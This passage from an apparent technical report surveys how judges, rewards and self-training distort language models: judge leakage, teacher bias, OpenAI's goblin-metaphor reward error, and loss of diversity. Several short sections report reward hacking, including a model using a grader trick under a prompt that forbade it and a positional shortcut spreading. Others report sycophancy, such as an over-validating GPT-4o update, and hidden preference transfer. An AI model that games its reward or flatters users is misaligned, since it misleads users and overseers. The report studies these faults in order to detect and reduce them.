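The scores near zero in the last row do not prove those two judges are fair, because the measure depends on disagreement between judges and misses any taste they share. If GPT-4o and Llama reward the same layout and their students have both learned it, each judge inflates both students' scores and the measure stays at zero. A check by three human annotators on 100 questions did suggest that Llama favoured its own students least and Gemini favoured its own most.

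Li and colleagues tested the other relations and training methods on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| What varied | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| **Relation between generator and judge** | |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| **How the student learned** | |
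| Imitating the generator's answers | 23.6% |
| DPO on pairs that the generator labelled | 5.2% |
| Four sample answers in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

Leakage was greatest when the judge had written the answers that the student imitated, and placing an intermediate model between them barely reduced it. In the inheritance tests, one Mistral model learned from the large model's answers and a second learned from the first. The large model favoured the second almost as much as the first.

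The DPO result is the most relevant to the self-rewarding loop because in both, the judge chooses between answers instead of writing them for imitation. The leakage was modest, at 5.2%, but it came from a single round of training on one set of labels. The length results show how much a preference can grow over several rounds. Nobody has yet reported the leakage score for each round of a self-rewarding loop.

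Leakage increased with the share of the generator's answers in the training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared. Mixing in data written by humans or other models therefore reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

### When one family writes, labels and evaluates

In the example above, a developer who used only GPT-4o as the judge would see a win rate of 55.1% for the student and would not know that Gemini would have given 36.8%. Repeating the evaluation with GPT-4o would give much the same result, and a newer GPT model might partly agree because it shares some of GPT-4o's tastes. If GPT-4o had also labelled the preference pairs, the developer could not see the problem in the training reward either.

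Asking a judge whether it is related to a student doesn't reliably reveal the relationship. When Li and colleagues asked the three judges to recognise their own students' answers, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, near or below chance. A small text classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carry clear traces of the generator, even though the judges that favour them can't identify them when asked.

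Those traces are partly stylistic. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their tone and rhythm while keeping the content, and the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. About half of the leakage remained in each case, perhaps because the rewriting was incomplete or because the students had also learned what to include in an answer. Questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, showed the least leakage.

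The study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues had this kind of overlap, since GPT-4's rankings trained the reward model and GPT-4 also judged the final comparison. Their 50.5% win rate may therefore include some leakage, which correcting for length would not remove. Yuan and colleagues separated these roles more, using Llama 2 to label the pairs, Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 to judge the results. This protects better against one model family's preferences, but answers still more than doubled in length.

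Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT outputs, ranked on average 1.33 places higher when GPT-4 judged them than when people voted. Of the several remedies they tested on human-labelled comparisons, warning the judge against favouritism had no benefit, while adjusting its verdicts by the bias it had shown on similar comparisons cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. This adjustment requires human verdicts, which synthetic preference data is meant to replace.

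### Judges that inherit a teacher's favourites

Large commercial judges are expensive, so developers often train a small model to imitate their verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the small judge also learns to favour its teacher's answers. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4, and another on those from GPT-3.5. They tested both on ordinary comparisons with human labels and on a set in which GPT-4 always wrote the worse answer, after being prompted to go off topic, leave things out or include factual errors.

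| Judge | Correct on ordinary comparisons (MT-Bench) | Correct when GPT-4 wrote the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained as a judge | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% |

The judge taught by GPT-4 looks like the best of the three on the usual test, but on the special set it chose the flawed answer more than four times out of five. Part of this may reflect a general preference for polished writing, since the untrained judge already scored well below chance and the one taught by GPT-3.5 did worse still. The judge taught by GPT-4 dropped even further, which is better evidence of bias towards its teacher.

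Discarding disputed labels did not solve the problem. When the researchers kept only the examples on which both teachers had chosen the same winner, the judge taught by GPT-4 still scored 18.0%, against 23.0% for the other judge. Both judges now had the same labels, so the remaining difference must have come from the written feedback. In one example, GPT-4's feedback praised citations and depth of reasoning, and a judge trained on such feedback rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that were off topic.

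Liu, Li and colleagues reduced the bias by using a second model to filter the labels and point out serious flaws missing from the feedback. This raised the score on the special set to 39.1% with GPT-3.5 as the second model and 37.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. However, a judge trained only on Qwen's verdicts scored 36.0% and did slightly better than the GPT-4-taught judge on MT-Bench, so changing the teacher alone produced most of the improvement in that case. All of these judges still scored below chance on the special set.

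### Strong policies from weak preferences

An imperfect judge does not necessarily ruin the policy. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) got good results from preference data made without any judge. They reused the prompts behind Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had used answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two Qwen models, and for every prompt they labeled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer the winner and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's the loser, without checking which was better.

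They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on these pairs. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The improvement cannot come only from pleasing a judge, because accuracy on GSM8K, which has an answer key, rose from 76.0% to 83.4%.

The crude labels agreed with GPT-4o's 80.5% of the time, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, no better than labeling by model size alone. About a fifth of the labels could therefore differ from a strong judge's without visible harm. The important factor was the difference in quality between winner and loser, which the researchers call the delta. In an earlier test with other weak answers, training Llama models to imitate the winners made them worse, while DPO on the same winners paired with their losers made them better.

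Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier that learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Let *a* measure how closely a model agrees with the truth, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier. The student can improve if

(*a*(better teacher) − *a*(weaker teacher)) · (1 − *a*(student)²) > *a*(student) · overlap

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.096 and *a*(student) is 0.81, so the overlap must stay below about 0.12. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap easily stays below this limit when the classifier has many inputs. With more than 2,000 inputs, at least 90% of such teacher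 pairs would improve the student, even though both teachers are weaker than the student.

### Biases that do not cancel

This result holds even with low-quality answers and scattered labelling mistakes, as long as the winner is better on average. It also holds when winners and losers share a fault equally, because only the difference between the teachers' errors affects the overlap. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally wordy, the pairs do not teach the policy to be wordy.

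It does not cover a fault that is consistently more common in the winners, especially if the policy already leans the same way. Geng and colleagues provide a striking example in an experiment designed to show how well the method works. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, which used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on pairs that differed in the number of headings:

| Training data | Headings per answer afterwards |
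|---|---|
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

No answer in the preference data had more than three headings, but the policy learned to turn nearly every word into one. DPO had taught it to add headings, but not how many. This is a success if the goal is more headings, but a serious fault if the judge merely has a slight preference for them. A developer who reads the winning answers will see nothing unusual.

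The assumption that errors point in random directions is also doubtful for language models, which are often trained on similar text and, as Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found, make many of the same mistakes. The assumption is weakest in a self-rewarding loop, where the judge and the student are the same model. Geng and colleagues avoided part of this risk because their labels depended only on which model had written an answer, so an answer's wording could not improve its label. They also trained on fixed pairs instead of letting the new policy write and label the next set. Even so, training on pairs in which the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer was preferred to one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the student worse, possibly because both answers were far better than the student's own and training lowered the probability of both.

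## How a reward error filled OpenAI's models with goblin metaphors

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes the phrase "Because ovens are filthy little goblins" among its examples from users. The models picked up this habit in much the same way as the small Llama model that learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traced it to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

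### From a verbal tic to one personality

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar when talking to them, so staff were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of the two words asked staff to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rate.

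Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time the analysis split the mentions by personality, a ChatGPT setting that adds a system prompt (standing instructions) to every conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension with language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

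OpenAI took this concentration as evidence that a general internet fashion was not the cause, since a fashion should have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but not enough, because internet culture provides the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can learn a word from internet text and use it rarely until a reward makes it common. OpenAI did not explain why its reward favoured creatures.

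### The same task with and without the word

To find out whether training was contributing to the habit, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not, and to check how each reward signal had scored them. Answers to a question about fantasy games are likely to mention goblins and may also be more playful, so if OpenAI had compared outputs across tasks, it could have mistaken an effect of the subject for an effect of the word.

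The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit, scoring outputs with creature words higher than those without them in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage is the share of datasets with higher scores and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. Without any preference, about half of the datasets should lean each way. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning towards the creatures. In 21 coin tosses, 16 or more heads would come up only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the datasets are reasonably independent.

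The comparison can't show whether the word "goblin" itself earned the extra reward. Answers that mention goblins may be more whimsical throughout, and that style may have earned it instead. The distinction makes little difference to the next policy, because reinforcement learning makes the whole answer more likely, including the goblin. It matters more for the repair, because a reward that favours a broader style will still favour it after someone deletes the word.

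Even a tiny preference could have been enough. Suppose a policy writes eight answers, and the reward gives seven the same score and the eighth, which contains a goblin, a score 0.02 higher. GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores within the group, gives the goblin answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the difference were 0.5. Real answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect. OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used, or whether a judge or a trained reward model produced the scores.

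### Growth outside the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

Equal relative growth can look unequal to users. If the rate of goblin mentions doubles from 4% to 8% of answers under the Nerdy setting and from 0.05% to 0.1% elsewhere, Nerdy still accounts for about two thirds of all mentions. In ChatGPT itself, however, growth between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was unequal even in relative terms. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which reads the figures from OpenAI's chart, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. So the habit spread, but apparently much more to the chattier settings.

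OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its attempts during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those attempts for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

After the fourth step, a model can learn to use "goblin" by imitating examples that contain it, even if the faulty reward is gone. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other tic words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

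OpenAI measured the reward's preference for these words, the parallel growth in their use during training, and their presence in the data. The extent to which the reused answers contributed is an inference. OpenAI did not publish a count of those examples or a comparison with older datasets. It also did not report training one model with the examples and another without them, which would have isolated their effect.

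The parallel growth suggests a more direct route. If it happened within one run of reinforcement learning, the model carried the habit from Nerdy conversations into others before anyone could have reused its answers as training data. But this evidence also lacks a control. A run without the Nerdy reward would show whether mentions outside the Nerdy prompt would have stayed flat.

We can't tell the two routes apart from GPT-5.5's results either. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the GPT-5.4 figures exclude Nerdy. The fine-tuning data could explain this, but so could the Nerdy reward, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause and may have included that reward.

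### Testing how far a habit spreads

The incident prompted an outside experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin". Each training run used a single system prompt, and they then tested the models under other prompts. They subtracted the average goblin rate under the other prompts from the rate under the training prompt, so a large gap means that the model used the word mainly under the prompt it was trained with.

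With a "playful mentor" prompt, much like OpenAI's description of Nerdy, the gap between the rate of goblin mentions under that prompt and the rate under other prompts was 61.9 percentage points. With "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was 16.6 points for Qwen3-4B, which mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training in a context close to the default changes that shared persona, while training in a distant one mostly changes behaviour in that context. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, a prompt's distance from the default, which they measured inside the model before training, correlated with the gap at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

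This evidence suggests that a model that learned goblin metaphors only by imitation under a Nerdy-like prompt would mostly have used them under that prompt. That makes the recycled answers more important in explaining the spread. If developers reused goblin answers under ordinary prompts, the habit would have spread much as it did with the helpful assistant.

Two other results from the same study support the direct route. When the researchers first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, flattery that it later learned under other prompts spread more widely, and the gap for flattery shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, so its personalities may be less separate than those of a fresh model. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, without recycling any outputs, to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could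 trick. The model learned the trick under one prompt and used it in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) also found that a rewarded shortcut spread. After training on mathematics problems in which option A was the rewarded position, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on roughly 72% to 80% of unrelated general-knowledge questions, compared with 24% to 32% after unbiased training. This effect was among the strongest, and other models showed less of it. Reinforcement learning can evidently spread a habit without reused data, but how much it did so at OpenAI is unknown.

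### Repairs that missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also filtered training data that contained creature words and removed the reward that favoured goblins. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after the retirement, mostly because the Nerdy personality had produced about two thirds of them. Retiring it did not change the underlying model.

The other two repairs act on training, and GPT-5.5's training had already started. When OpenAI began testing that model in Codex, employees immediately noticed its affinity for goblins. The company added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the public found the instruction, which appeared twice in Codex's open-source code, before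 OpenAI had explained it.

An instruction of this kind hides the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The model-comparison service Arena, which had added no such instruction, posted a chart of creature words in its own traffic that confirmed the habit. OpenAI's April account includes no goblin rates for a model trained after the repairs, so readers can't tell from it how well the filter and the new reward worked.

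Zhao and colleagues tested a repair that does not require anyone to identify the habit. While a model trains under one prompt, a penalty keeps the answers it gives without a system prompt close to the original model's. In the goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut Qwen's goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% but left the habit intact under the training prompt. The same penalty would have confined OpenAI's goblins to the Nerdy prompt without correcting the reward. In the programming experiment, it cut the trick to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

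### Habits without a keyword

OpenAI caught this error because "goblin" is rare, odd and easy to search for. A small rise in its use stands out against a low baseline, employees remember seeing the word, and a program can sort thousands of outputs by whether they contain it. Even so, OpenAI ran the first count only because one researcher had noticed the creatures, and it didn't find the cause until the following spring.

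The models' habit was to use goblins as metaphors for other things, such as ovens, and questions about creatures do not test for that. Just before OpenAI's explanation appeared, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* put simple questions to several GPT models and concluded that the evidence went against a training artefact. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

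Counting words also has limits, because a count includes legitimate uses, such as some of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend comparing a word's frequency with its frequency in human writing that has the same purpose, and having people judge whether each use fits its context. They also warn that banning words can change a text's wording without changing the judgments behind it.

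Their review recalls an earlier OpenAI error that had no keyword to search for. In 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model validate users too readily. Standard evaluations and preference signals missed the problem, and the company later withdrew the update. Unwarranted agreement can take any wording, so it can't be counted directly, as gradual growth in length can. To run the with-and-without comparison on it, a developer would need a person or a judge to decide which answers contain it, and a judge that favors agreement may not mark it as a fault.

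Coding styles can spread unnoticed too. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a policy that wrote its own software tools earned more reward early on when it split the code into helper functions. By the sixth training step it was writing elaborate helpers, but the function name that the tool advertised no longer matched any of them. The researchers could not see this fault from the reward curve alone and found it through a separate count of mismatched names.

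In the hardest cases, a reader can find no sign of the evaluator's bias in the text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write lists of invented syllables or of numbers. A judge told to love a certain animal, or fine-tuned to prefer it, scored the lists, and the policy learned only from those scores. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the policy's own preference shifted detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a policy whose judge preferred another. In the number lists, the judge's preference appeared as a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. The shifts in preference were small, often a few percent in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the policy.

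Filtering out the few visible traces may not help either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a teacher model that became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Student models trained on its single replies, which cannot show such a change, still picked up the habit and described it in detail when questioned. Removing the six training examples that mentioned this behaviour in other characters, along with some other examples, did not make the students any less likely to confess to it.

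## Loss of diversity over repeated rounds of self-training

Over several rounds of self-training, a policy can settle on one method, or on one wrong answer, while its average score keeps rising. It is much harder to notice what a policy has stopped writing than to notice something new, such as the goblins that OpenAI's staff noticed in their models' writing. Researchers usually look for this loss of diversity by giving the policy many attempts at each problem and checking whether any succeed.

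### Higher accuracy with lower coverage

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Take ten problems, each of which a policy solves 30% of the time. Suppose that after training it solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the other five:

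| Policy | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves all ten problems 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Solves five 90% of the time and five never | 0.45 | 0.50 |

First-attempt accuracy has risen by half, but the next round of self-training will produce no correct solutions to five of the problems, no matter how many attempts the developer samples.

Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

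pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 0.77. Substituting the observed rate of 2/16 into the first formula gives 0.66, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting several values of *k*, from 1 to 256, because accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions.

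*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k depends only on how often the policy is right, so it doesn't measure how the right answers differ from one another. If pruning removes one of two equally good styles, as in the example at the start of the report, pass@k can stay the same at every *k*.

Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics using either GRPO or rejection sampling that kept only the shortest correct solution. The GRPO policy solved 63.4% of test problems on the first attempt, and the rejection-sampling policy solved 57.1%. With 32 attempts, both solved about 97%. But the GRPO policy's correct solutions were less varied, with 44% of their three-word sequences distinct, compared with 51% after rejection sampling.

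Self-training doesn't always reduce a policy's diversity. Rejection sampling increased the number of different answers per problem, but much of the increase came from new kinds of wrong answers, and the policy ended slightly less accurate than the model it started from.

### Narrowing with a perfect filter

A policy can lose coverage even when the filter on its training data makes no mistakes. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote short programs to transform text, such as names or dates, as a few examples showed. An interpreter ran each program and checked whether its output was exactly right on further examples the policy had not seen. The policy then trained on its own correct programs for two rounds.

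| Test set | Policy | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained policy was ahead at 8 attempts but behind at 64, and Strozzi found the same reversal at 64 in all four repetitions of the training. On the easier set, the extra attempts added 22 points before training and 8.5 afterwards. Yet the number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so a developer who checked the variety of the data would have been reassured.

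Even with a perfect filter, the training data favors whatever the policy already does often. With eight attempts per problem, a problem the policy solves 90% of the time supplies about seven accepted solutions, while one it solves 5% of the time supplies none about two-thirds of the time. Rare methods for solving a single problem are often missing from the data for the same reason. Strozzi also trained each policy only on the newest round's data, without the reference examples that could have slowed the drift.

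Some of the narrowing would happen even without filtering. In principle, a model that trains on a fair sample of its own output should not drift in any direction. Suppose it gives a common answer 96% of the time and a rare one 4% of the time. Training on the common answer pushes the model towards it with a strength of 0.04, the gap between the answer's current probability and 1. Training on the rare answer pushes the model the other way with a strength of 0.96. The common answer comes up 24 times as often, so the two pushes cancel out on average.

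Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied what upsets this balance. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on its unfiltered answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They tracked the entropy of the answers, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The entropy fell by 60% over four rounds.

Two ordinary settings were responsible:

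- **Top-p sampling.** The sampler left out the least likely words, and wherever one word had a probability of at least 95%, it always chose that word. The rare answer in the example would never appear, so only the push towards the common one would remain. This applied to 73% of the words at the start and 90% at the end, because a narrower model triggers the rule more often.
- **Repeated training.** The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that one answer instead of towards its own range of answers.

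The model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round when it used truncation and trained on each answer more than once. It kept 85.6% without the truncation, and 94.4% when it trained on each answer only once. Entropy stayed flat when Sumit and colleagues made both changes, but they did only one run of that version.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly changed over the five rounds, but among the fifth of the answers in which the model was most confident, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This is a problem for pipelines that use the policy's own confidence as a filter. In a single run, such a filter made the overconfidence worse.

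Narrowing isn't always harmful, and it probably helped in the Apple experiment on unfiltered programs. It also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can raise or lower a model's diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Wrong answers that a faulty filter locks in

A filter that accepts wrong answers can do further damage. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5 7B answer the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, judge its own answers and train on those it accepted. The filter was weak from the start, with about 57% of accepted answers correct, compared with about 53% of all answers. Within two or three rounds, filtering brought almost no improvement. Coverage rose when the model had few attempts and fell when it had many.

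Song and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two verifiers that did not change between rounds. When they filtered with the true answers, coverage at many attempts held up over the rounds. When they filtered with Qwen-1.5 72B, which is ten times larger than the policy but still fallible, coverage fell as before. They attribute the drop to questions on which the policy concentrates on a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

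An example shows how this can happen while accuracy is still improving. On one question, the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, a tempting wrong answer 40% and assorted other answers 30%. The verifier accepts the tempting answer 90% of the time and the right one 60% of the time, perhaps because the correct solution takes an unusual route. It rejects everything else. If each new policy copies the accepted answers exactly, the right answer's share goes from 30% to 33%, then 25%, then 18%. The first round looks like progress because the verifier removes the obvious errors. After that, the right answer loses share because the verifier accepts the tempting one more often.

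The result with true answers seems to contradict Strozzi's, in which a perfect filter did not preserve coverage. Task difficulty may explain the difference. Given enough attempts, even Rath and colleagues' small model solved nearly all of the school problems, so narrowing could do little to reduce coverage. Strozzi's policy failed on about a third of the easier tasks even with 64 attempts. Still, the 72B verifier lowered coverage on the same school problems where true answers preserved it, so the verifier's errors must themselves have reduced coverage.

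Keeping earlier data only partly protects diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tested biased selection on simple statistical distributions instead of language. The rarest group vanished at two of the three sample sizes when each round's data replaced the previous round's. It survived when the data accumulated, but its share still shrank.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

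An answer key also lets lucky guesses through. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a stricter filter on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. The filter accepted a solution only if the answer was right and the working passed three checks:

1. A program recalculated every equation it could find, and at least 80% had to be correct.
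2. A quantity could not change sharply between distant steps without explanation.
3. Counts of people or objects had to be whole numbers and could not be negative.

The policy trained on the accepted solutions, and the process repeated for five rounds. Zhang measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which compares the wording of different solutions to the same problem. A higher score means the solutions share more phrases.

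| Filter | Self-BLEU after round 1 | After round 5 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.64 | 73.2% |
| Most common answer | 0.31 | 0.40 | 85.1% |
| Right answer | 0.31 | 0.41 | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 0.30 | 0.35 | 91.0% |

The model began at 80.5% accuracy, so unfiltered training made it less accurate. The strictest filter removed about a third of the solutions with right answers and still produced the most varied policy of the four. Zhang attributes this to the other filters letting the policy settle on faulty shortcuts that happen to work.

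The comparison with unfiltered training exaggerates the benefit of checking. The unfiltered pipeline kept one random solution per problem, while the filtered ones could keep several, so the unfiltered policy saw fewer examples of how solutions can differ. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, and their Self-BLEU scores differ by 0.06. Self-BLEU also measures wording, so two solutions that use the same method can still score as different.

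The checker can't read arithmetic written in words, and a solution without any readable equations passes the first check automatically. The policy apparently did not learn to exploit this by avoiding equations. After five rounds, its correct solutions contained an average of 5.8 readable equations, compared with 4.4 for the policy whose filter checked only answers.

### A judge's preference for familiar text

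For jokes, stories and advice there is no right answer to check, and a judge has to choose among many good ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that even a small preference for familiar text then narrows what a model writes. They describe the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*true(*x*, *y*) + α · log πref(*y* | *x*) + noise

*r*true is the answer's real quality. πref is the probability that a base model, one without instruction training, gives to the answer, used here to measure how typical the text is. The weight α is how much the rater favours typical text.

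To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and looked at which answer the raters found more helpful. α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the preference for predictable answers could reflect real quality.

Suppose a developer trains a policy to maximise this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best possible policy is then

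π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ πref(*y* | *x*)^γ · exp(*r*true(*x*, *y*) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers the second factor is the same, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If the base model tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%.

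The derivation covers one round of training but extends to several. If each round starts from the latest policy and the judge's scoring stays the same, the exponent in this example grows by 1 per round. After three rounds, the exponent is 4 and the favoured joke has a share of 84%. If the policy is its own judge and rates its latest favourites as typical, the exponent doubles every round. After three rounds, it is 8 and the share is 96%.

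Zhang and colleagues measured human raters, so applying their finding to model judges is an assumption, though a plausible one for models that learned from human text and human ratings. They also measured the variety of poems from successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4% on their scale, and the score dropped to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training on answers labelled by GPT-4o. The second drop is what we would expect if the judge preferred familiar text. The first drop was larger and came before any preference data was used, so typicality bias cannot be the only cause.

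The narrowing can extend to names and plot details. Given the opening words "Without a goodbye," a model wrote three stories in a row in which a woman called Elara vanished, leaving a cold side of the bed.

### Filters that widened coverage

Filtering has increased coverage in some pipelines. Zhou and colleagues used a strict launch check that raised coverage of unseen game briefs from 84% to 100%. The accepted games also came from more of the 111 training briefs each round, rising from 48 to 77 and then 101. In their programming experiment, training on programs that passed every test raised coverage at eight attempts from 41.5% to 44.8%.

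These gains are compatible with Strozzi's losses. In Strozzi's experiment, coverage also rose at eight attempts, and the loss appeared only at 64. The game experiment went up to only 32 attempts, and much of its improvement came from rare successes becoming common. Zhou and colleagues also kept the reference projects in every round and retrained from the original weights each time, which should limit the loss of diversity.

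*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports gains that are harder to explain as rare successes becoming common. It trains a policy on the consensus among its own answers, without an answer key. As might be expected, the answers became more uniform. On one set of competition problems, the average share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer rose from 68% to 81%. Yet on problems that the original model had never solved, coverage at 32 attempts rose by 33.3 points. In a fresh test with 64 attempts, the trained policy stayed ahead at every *k*.

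Detailed criticism may also help preserve variety. When a policy revised its solutions in response to Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier, pass@k generally improved over the first ten rounds. Because these revisions didn't change the model's weights, they avoided the narrowing that comes from repeated training.

### Sampling different approaches on purpose

Developers can also make the candidates more varied before filtering them. The simplest method is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. This changes the candidates' wording more readily than their approach.

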